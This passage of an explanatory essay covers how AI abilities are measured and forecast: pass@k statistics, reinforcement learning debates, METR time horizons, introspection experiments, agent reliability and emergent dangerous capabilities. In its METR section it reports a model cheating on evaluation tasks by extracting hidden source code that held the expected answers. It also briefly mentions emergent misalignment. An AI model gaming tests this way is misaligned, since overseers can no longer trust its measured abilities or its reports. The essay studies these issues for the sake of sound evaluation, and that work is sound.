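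- *Computational limitations:* the model can't do enough processing before it has to answer. Letting it write out intermediate steps may help.
- *Mechanistic interference:* another process in the network gets in the way. The small network that learned to add by rotation is a possible example, since memorised answers hid the new method while it formed.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn that a model's way of solving a problem can differ from the human way and still be general. By that standard, the fact that Qwen's mechanism also handles photographs would not by itself show that Qwen doesn't understand beliefs.

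Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss models that miscount the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. They point out that people make predictable mistakes too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. A failure should lower our confidence that a system has an ability only to the extent that lacking the ability explains the failure better than the alternatives do.

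### Excuses that can be wrong

So many explanations are available that a model's defenders can find one for every failure. For example, they could have said that GPT-3.5 understood beliefs and that its failures came from separate difficulties with plastic bags, illiteracy, trusted friends and telephones.

We can test an excuse for a model's failure by checking what it predicts. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because of how the word is split into tokens, it should count correctly when the letters have spaces between them. If it still fails, the excuse was wrong. Excusing GPT-3.5's failures on Ullman's changes takes a different excuse for almost every change, whereas a habit of repeating the label or the cat's first location explains most of the failures.

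Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used this approach on both a failure and a success. Their tests included recognising a *faux pas*, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know something. GPT-4 did poorly, while Meta's LLaMA2 beat the human participants. The researchers then varied how likely the speaker was to know, and found that the original scores had ranked the two models the wrong way round. GPT-4 had drawn the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. LLaMA2's lead was illusory and may have come from a tendency to say that people don't know things, whatever the story.

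A follow-up question needs a control, because it may give away the answer. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When asked "Why?", it corrected itself, and the researchers gave it half the marks. It may have had the ability and needed a second attempt, or it may have taken the question as a hint that it was wrong. Asking "Why?" after correct answers too would help distinguish these explanations. If Claude abandoned correct answers just as readily, the correction would be poor evidence that it understood what Jake believed.

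A score also depends on how the test items were chosen. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4o correctly answered only 9 per cent of questions about theory-of-mind stories that a program had selected to be difficult. That score shows that such stories are easy to find, but not how often GPT-4o would fail on ordinary ones.

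## How often a model must succeed before it "can"

Most claims about what a model can do leave out how often it succeeds. One run is enough to show that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in his record time, but nobody would say that a pilot can land a plane if only one landing in ten goes well. Harding and Sharadin's word "reliably" does not specify a rate, so two testers who choose different rates can reach opposite verdicts on the same answers.

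### One success in k attempts, or k out of k

Pass@k is a lenient standard, since one correct answer in k attempts is enough. Its opposite, which researchers write as pass^k, counts a problem as solved only if all k attempts are correct. If each attempt has the same chance of success p and the attempts are independent, then

at least one success in k attempts: 1 − (1 − p)^k

success in all k attempts: p^k

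| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 256 | Eight out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 92% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% | practically 0 |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 92% |

A model that nearly always fails can therefore do as well on the lenient standard as a model that nearly always succeeds does on the strict one.

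In practice testers don't know p. They run n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k from those. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the usual formula, which Mark Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts and k = 5, it is 56/252, so pass@5 is 78 per cent.

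The matching estimate for all-k success is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *AgentWorld* (2026) applies it to an agent that succeeds in 8 trials out of 10. For k = 8, pass@k is 100 per cent and pass^k is 2.2 per cent, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. The formula is correct on average over many tasks, but ten trials are too few to estimate that chance reliably for any one task. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, the chance is 17 per cent. One more success in the ten trials would have raised the estimate to 20 per cent, and two more would have raised it to 100.

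Models with the same average score can differ in how reliably they solve each problem. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark. If it has an even chance of solving any problem on each attempt, then in eight attempts it will solve over 99 per cent of the problems at least once and 0.4 per cent every time. If it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, it will solve 50 per cent at least once and the same 50 per cent every time.

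### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. In the kind of reinforcement learning at issue, a checking program rewards correct solutions, and the trained models score higher than the *base* models they started from. Much of the dispute depends on the choice of k, the number of attempts a model gets at each problem.

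In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that the training makes this reasoning more frequent but reduces the range of problems a model can solve at all.

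With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5 per cent. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of its 25. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

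A large enough k makes any such claim empty, since even Harding and Sharadin's random program would eventually succeed. Yue and colleagues accept this, but point out that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which anyone can run. That is a better answer about practicality than about ability, because a model with a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,024. Few teachers would say that a pupil who solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can do it.

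*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tightens the standard in another way and reaches a different answer. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. The paper compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with its trained version, using another language model to judge the reasoning and checking some of it by hand. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024.

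Rewarding a model only for correct answers can still improve its reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty reasoning 20 per cent, and that the model reasons soundly in 30 per cent of its attempts. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Attempts with sound reasoning earn 0.49 more than this on average, and attempts with faulty reasoning earn 0.21 less. Training makes above-average attempts more likely, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

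This argument shows why sound reasoning should become more frequent, which Yue and colleagues don't deny, but it doesn't show that the base model was incapable of it. The measurements are better evidence against their claim, but depend on the judge. Base models often write badly formatted answers, so a judge that marked untidy reasoning as wrong would favour the trained model. Reading the answers by hand makes this mistake less likely, but Yue and colleagues could do so for only a few dozen problems.

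Work from 2026 suggests that the training does several things at once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving a model's existing skills can bring new problems within reach, because every step in a long chain of reasoning must be right, as in a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in 1,250 attempts, and will probably fail 256 times in a row. At 95 per cent per step, it will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. Most people would say that the model can now do something it couldn't do before, even though none of the steps is new.

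*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had solved dropped out. These losses increasingly offset the gains, so a model can learn to solve new problems even as its total falls. However, failing 256 times does not show that the base model could never solve a problem. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time, so some of these problems would have become "solvable" in a second round of attempts without any training. This objection applies less to a further experiment, in which restricting training to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning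 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable training regime can take a model beyond its base.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where repeated attempts help most. Ordinary training can make a model stop solving these problems even as its single-attempt score improves. The paper recommends reporting how many problems a model has lost this way and distinguishing three effects of training: preserving rare successes, making common ones more reliable, and discovering new ones.

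A base model's rare successes are a warning to anyone who has to judge a model before release. *The Flexibility Trap* treats a high pass@k as a sign that reinforcement learning has correct solutions to reinforce, since it can reward only solutions that the model sometimes produces. A task that a model completes once in 256 attempts may become routine after more training, but a tester who tried it eight times would most likely have recorded the ability as absent.

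### METR's time horizon

METR builds the success rate into its best-known measure of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

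P(success) = σ(b(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the point at which the same curve passes through 80 per cent.

The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Extending the curve through those two points would give a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

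Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Before METR corrected a modelling mistake, its estimates for this model were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent and just over one hour at 80 per cent. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is presumably for 50 per cent success, METR's usual headline rate. If Astra's curve is about as steep as those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, its 80 per cent horizon would be between three and seven hours.

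### What a horizon of one week means

METR warns that these numbers are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster at tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks are also self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. Agents did substantially worse when METR had their work judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

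On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. "Can" and "cannot" adequately describe GPT-5's performance on about two-thirds of these tasks, so the disagreement about what success rate counts as "can" concerns only the remaining third.

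The longest time horizons are the least certain. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May it described any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. METR explained in March that the correction to its model had cut recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent but changed earlier ones less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

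Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always raise its difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. For those systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

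The horizon also depends on what counts as a success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. They show an ability to find weaknesses in a test environment rather than the ability METR was trying to measure, though finding weaknesses may matter more for safety than the task itself.

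METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that required judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

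Companies have also begun to publish success rates for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines coding agents inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

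*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. These figures imply that the companies' own 80 per cent horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Such short horizons are consistent with the 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent could then complete nearly half of those tasks and still fail a fifth of the 12-minute ones.

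The comparison is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a forecast for office work, but it is weaker evidence of what the models lack, because some real requests are vague or impossible. If a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed more than 80 per cent of the time.

### An awareness that shows up one time in five

Anthropic uses the words "emergent" and "ability" in its account of a behaviour that usually does not occur. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes tests of whether Claude models can detect changes to their own internal states. The researchers recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated question. They told the model that somebody might have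 injected a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before the change had affected any text it could have read back.

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and only when the researchers injected the pattern at the best layer and strength. With no injection, Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. The paper calls the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

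The lack of false alarms makes the 20 per cent success rate stronger evidence than it would be alone, because a model that claimed to notice something at random would also have done so in the control trials. The result is good evidence that something inside the network sometimes registers the change. That is enough for an ability, if we mean one like Bolt's, but not for a monitoring tool. If somebody had tampered with half of all runs, a model that reported a thought would almost certainly be right, but a run with no report would still have a 44 per cent chance of having been tampered with.

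"Emergent" is no clearer here. In Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says the behaviour "emerged without training", which is the untrained sense of the word. But as Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) notes, the training text contains many examples of people reflecting on their thoughts. Those examples could teach a model how to talk about introspection, though they would not by themselves explain how it detects an injected pattern. The two most capable models also did best overall, which suggests the scale sense, but the trend was uneven. Some older models tended to refuse the task, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better, so part of the difference between models came from how readily they refused.

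The word "awareness" adds another difficulty. According to Axios, Lindsey avoided "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction associations. Under the paper's definition, introspective awareness requires a model to represent internally that it is in a certain state before reporting that state, and the researchers acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence for this.

### The same task, run again

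Most benchmark results come from one run per task, which cannot distinguish a dependable success from a lucky one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also considers how much an agent's steps and costs vary between runs. Even if an agent always succeeds, its work is hard to audit when it takes different steps each time.

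*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on agents that attempted 50 tasks repeatedly. They passed 19.3 per cent of single runs, but passed all five runs in a sequence only 13.8 per cent of the time. They passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time. If each run had had the same 19.3 per cent chance of passing, the agents would have passed five in a row only about 0.03 per cent of the time. They were therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, much like GPT-5 on METR's two-hour tasks.

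An average score can hide how much a model's results vary between runs. Results varied on 18 per cent of tasks for the steadiest model and on 46 per cent for the least steady, yet each model's average changed by 0.03 at most. Repeats tended to score lower where the benchmark's original run had succeeded and higher where it had failed, so the shifts nearly cancelled out. Single runs are therefore probably enough for ranking models, but not for finding out whether an agent can do a particular task.

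Agents can fail consistently as well as succeed consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work in several stages, divides its tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts at every task it got right at least once. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and the failures tended to recur. More attempts would do little to help a user whose agent keeps making the same mistake.

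### Choosing a rate for the decision

For misuse, a rare success can be enough. If a model writes a working attack program in 1 per cent of attempts, an attacker needs about a hundred attempts on average and can discard the failures. Pass@k is then the right measure, with k set to the number of attempts the attacker can make. But it assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. An attacker can test a program for breaking into a computer by running it, but a novice with 256 sets of laboratory instructions, one of them correct, may have no safe or affordable way to find the correct one. Defenders can also lower k, for instance by closing accounts after repeated suspicious requests. A statement that a model "can" assist an attack should therefore specify a number of attempts and a way of checking them, as should any threshold in a company's safety framework.

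In deployment, the rare event that matters is failure. An agent that handles each payment correctly 99 per cent of the time will make about ten mistakes in 1,000 payments. If mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, the better measure is all-k success, the chance that all k attempts succeed, with k as large as the number of uses between human checks. If a programmer reviews every result and can easily discard bad ones, a model that succeeds half the time may still save work. METR's 50 per cent horizon is useful for comparing models and following trends, because the curve of success against task length is easiest to measure near its middle. To decide whether to use a model in either case, people also need to know how many attempts it gets and how much harm its mistakes would do.

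Showing that failures are rare takes far more testing than showing that a success is possible. A model that fails once in a hundred uses has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 tests without a failure. To show with similar confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure, on tasks that resemble those the model will be used for.

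## Whether emergence makes dangerous abilities unpredictable

Testers can run thousands of trials on a finished model, but a developer about to train a larger one would like to know beforehand whether it will be dangerous. Researchers who study emergence disagree about whether this is possible. Some argue that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, so a dangerous one could develop without warning. Others argue that the apparent jumps result from how abilities are scored, so people will be able to predict any danger.

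### From sudden jumps to unexpected danger

Ganguli and colleagues gave the warning in 2022. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made a similar argument for regulating the most capable models. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's loss falls predictably as developers scale it up, but its score on a particular task can jump.
2. Nobody can reliably predict which scores will jump, or when.
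3. Dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, may jump in the same way.
4. A developer may therefore train and release a dangerous model without knowing it.

The evidence for step 1 is mixed, since only some jumps remain when the metric is changed. Even a real jump may come with some warning. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved the problem they were written for rose from 6 to 13 per cent as model size grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. Testing the smaller model would already have shown that it could solve some of the problems.

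Step 3 is an analogy. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples, such as three-digit addition, are "relatively anodyne". But the mirage argument itself gives a reason to expect jumps in long, dangerous tasks. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and fails if any step fails. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 95 to 99 per cent would raise its chance of completing the attack from 0.6 to 37 per cent. This jump doesn't come from a tester's choice of metric, because the attack either works or doesn't. A model's help to a human attacker may grow more gradually, since a person can fix the steps that the model gets wrong.

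Step 4 can be true even if no ability ever jumps. Anderljung and colleagues' "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" includes abilities that developers miss because they cannot test for everything, and abilities that people add after release through fine-tuning, better prompts or new tools. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any topic and so use the full range of GPT-3's abilities, without any sudden change in GPT-3 itself.

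A gradual improvement can still surprise people who did not test for it. If four successive models would score 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent on some task, but the developer tests only the fourth, it first learns of the ability when the success rate is already 70 per cent.

### From smooth curves to reassurance

The opposite argument appears in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about the mirage paper from the university's institute for human-centred AI. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable models with "emergent capabilities". The article's answer has four steps:

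1. Abilities seem to jump only because researchers chose harsh metrics.
2. Under fairer metrics, the same abilities improve smoothly with model size.
3. People can foresee what improves smoothly.
4. Nobody will therefore stumble on artificial general intelligence by accident. In the words of Rylan Schaeffer, the paper's lead author, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

Step 1 is stronger than the paper's claim, which was only that some reported abilities may be mirages. Step 2 also has counterexamples. The small addition networks that differed only in their random seeds still split into two groups under a continuous metric. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* reports that on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance stayed flat and then rose even when measured by the probability of the correct answer.

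Step 3 is the weakest, because a smooth measure helps only if forecasters can extrapolate it accurately and convert it into a success rate on the task. A small error in the measure can become a large error in that rate. In the 100-step attack, a forecaster who expects 98 per cent accuracy per step will predict success 13 per cent of the time. If the true accuracy is 99 per cent, the attack will succeed 37 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as predicted.

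*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) helped to show how hard the conversion is. All three people who wrote the mirage paper contributed to it. The study covered five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and measured for each question how closely a model's result followed the amount of computation used to train it. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer followed computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of questions. Comparing the correct answer only with the other options on offer reduced that share to 40 per cent, and converting the result to accuracy weakened the relation further.

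Scores on these multiple-choice benchmarks are hard to predict because they depend on how the model treats each wrong option as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them gets the remaining 0.6, it answers wrongly. The Brier score made LaMDA's curves look smooth, but it does not avoid this problem, because it would be 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out these fluctuations either.

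### In-context learning and "no existential threat"

Another reassuring argument is that most apparently emergent abilities come from in-context learning. Lu and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath, made this argument in 2024. The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), defines emergent abilities as the ability to complete tasks that a model has never come across, which is close to the untrained sense. It says the team ran thousands of experiments and concluded that in-context learning, memory and command of language can together account for what language models can and cannot do. For example, when a model answers questions about social situations, the team attributes this to in-context learning and not to knowledge of such situations.

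If that is right, models should not show these abilities when they get no examples and have had no training in following instructions. That result would show what a model needs in order to display an ability, but not that the model lacks it. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has the ability if it reliably succeeds when given examples that make the task clear without supplying the answers.

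The release also uses "in-context learning" to mean completing a task from a few examples in one place and following instructions in another. Under the second, broader meaning, nearly everything a chatbot does in reply to a request is in-context learning, so it is hard to imagine an ability that would count against the theory.

From these findings, the university concluded that language models have no potential to master new skills without explicit instruction, are "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", and pose no existential threat. It added that developers can keep releasing ever larger models "without safety concerns", though people could still misuse them. But misuse is a safety concern, and someone who wants to misuse a model will provide explicit instructions. A model that can follow instructions for almost any task is more useful to that person than one that cannot.

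Whether the rest follows depends partly on what "emergent" means. In the scale sense, the finding is not very reassuring, because in-context learning tends to improve as models grow, and a larger model could gain a dangerous ability that way. In the organisation sense, in-context learning may itself be emergent, since it seems to depend partly on attention heads that form during training and continue repeated sequences. If "emergent" means "a case of in-context learning", the study has confirmed that language models have emergent abilities.

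The conclusion is best supported in the untrained sense of "emergent". A model that needs to be told what to do seems less likely to pursue a plan of its own. But instructions can be vague enough that the model chooses how to carry them out, and training can change its behavior in ways nobody requested, as in emergent misalignment. Researchers reported that effect only after the press release, and it is a propensity rather than an ability, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

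The university also predicted that models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. This was wrong about language models in general, since GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The team could reply that developers trained newer models to reason, so the skill did not come from growth alone. This reply would defend the team's account of where abilities come from, but not the claim that such models will remain safe.

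The researchers' own statements are more careful than the headline. Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking linked to specific threats. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author, was responding to the fear that larger models would unpredictably acquire reasoning and planning. Tayyar Madabushi accepted that fake news and fraud were real risks, but thought it premature to regulate AI on the basis of an existential risk. This view was defensible on the evidence available in 2024, though that evidence could not rule out danger.

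### Extending a trend that has already started

Forecasts are easiest when models can already do part of a task, but even then their record is uneven. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39 per cent) improved in the smooth way the usual formula assumes. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose suddenly, or fell as models improved at predicting text.

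Small changes to a test could also change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used more answer options and differed in other details. Some apparent irregularity came from testing too narrow a range of models. The results mean that a forecaster cannot assume a method that worked on one task will work on the next, though Lourie and colleagues do not conclude that prediction is impossible.

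Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get better forecasts by measuring more than whether a model's answers are right. They give the model a solution written by an expert (in their experiments, usually a stronger AI model) and measure how well it predicts each next token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the steps before it.

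The researchers used measurements from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error averaged 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the model's loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. On individual benchmarks it ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 points. This is a strong result, but it comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems or multi-step agent tasks. The method also requires a worked solution to each task, so someone would have to write out the dangerous procedure for a weapons test, and the method cannot be used for tasks that nobody has thought of.

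Forecasts across many developers' models have other limits. The S-shaped curves in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* held up well for later models on four of six benchmarks, but the test covered only amounts of computation that earlier models had already used. It shows that the best scores at a given amount of computation were fairly stable. It doesn't show that anyone could predict the scores that much more computation would produce.

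Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores from release dates instead. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating in a public contest where users vote for the better of two answers, then an S-shaped curve from that rating to its benchmark score. When the method was fitted to older models and tested on newer leading ones, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points.

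In February 2025, researchers forecast that by the beginning of 2026, agents would score 54 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, with a simple set of tools and 87 per cent with the best available ones. On Cybench, a hacking test, the two forecasts were 55 and 66 per cent. The 33-point gap on the software test means that even a perfect forecast of the model would leave much unknown about what people could do with it. The gap was already large when the forecasts were made, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent on the software test with the researchers' simple tools and 62 per cent with the best public ones.

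### Forecasting an ability before it appears

The harder case, and the one the warning is about, is a task on which every existing model scores at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* uses the fact that fine-tuned models start to beat chance earlier than models with only a few examples in the prompt. It describes the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A sets how fast the score rises, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on D examples moves this threshold to

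E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C come from fitting the curve to the results. The researchers fine-tuned models of 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data, then followed the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They checked the predicted threshold against models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, it was within 0.1 of the true loss.

The researchers could predict the threshold only a little in advance. On MMLU and GSM8K, they needed models trained with about a quarter of the computation required to reach it, and on CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, about half. That range is too short to have covered the step from GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model to its 175-billion-parameter one, a thirteenfold increase. OpenAI had made predictions across a thousandfold increase, but for tasks on which small models already beat chance. The researchers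 also predicted that models like Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

Another approach is to watch for changes inside the network. Most evidence that such changes give early warning is retrospective, but Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, fixed the forecasting rule before running the final tests. Howe trained small two-layer networks on an artificial language and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. The signal was an attention head beginning to focus on the previous token, a known step towards this ability.

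In 30 networks that differed only in their random seeds, the signal appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of the length of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but predicted the ability only 50 steps ahead. Howe then applied the fixed rule to 20 new networks, half with a different design and half trained on a different language. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in 19 of them.

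Howe also built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The signal then gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn to continue sequences. Combining the signal with an early change in the networks' behaviour removed the false alarms, but designing that combination required knowing how the ability works. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a large model would plan a cyberattack, so the method is far from being able to forecast that ability.

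### A test that could settle the question

A fair test would need forecasts made before training. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with ten times the computation used for its predecessor. Forecasters would list tasks on which current models do no better than chance, including harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. They would publish their estimates of the probability that the new model will pass each task. Testers who had not seen the forecasts would then try hard to get the model to succeed at each one.

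One model would not be enough to test the forecasts. Zhao and colleagues point out that when training can succeed or fail by chance, a forecast has to cover the probability of success as well as the score of a successful run. Over several generations, models should pass about 10 per cent of the tasks that forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance, and about 90 per cent of those they gave a 90 per cent chance. Forecasters would also have to distinguish likely passes from unlikely ones, because giving every task the same average probability could look accurate without warning anyone which abilities to expect. If they managed this across tenfold increases in computation, Schaeffer's "we should be able to see it coming" would be right about the listed tasks. If models kept passing tasks that forecasters had considered nearly impossible, Ganguli and colleagues' warning would be right.

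To find abilities missing from the list, a separate team would have to explore each new model without a fixed set of tasks and count the serious abilities that nobody had thought to forecast. Each would be a surprise of the kind Anderljung and colleagues describe, even if it had developed smoothly. If the team found none, a more thorough search might still find some.

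## What companies and governments count as a dangerous capability

To forecast or test for dangerous abilities, people must first decide which ones count as dangerous. The largest AI companies have done this in published safety policies, which set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company plans stronger protections or recommends them to the whole industry. The European Union has a similar code of practice. All these documents use the term "capabilities", but the capability in question may be that of a model, a system or a person using one.

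### Whose ability the thresholds describe

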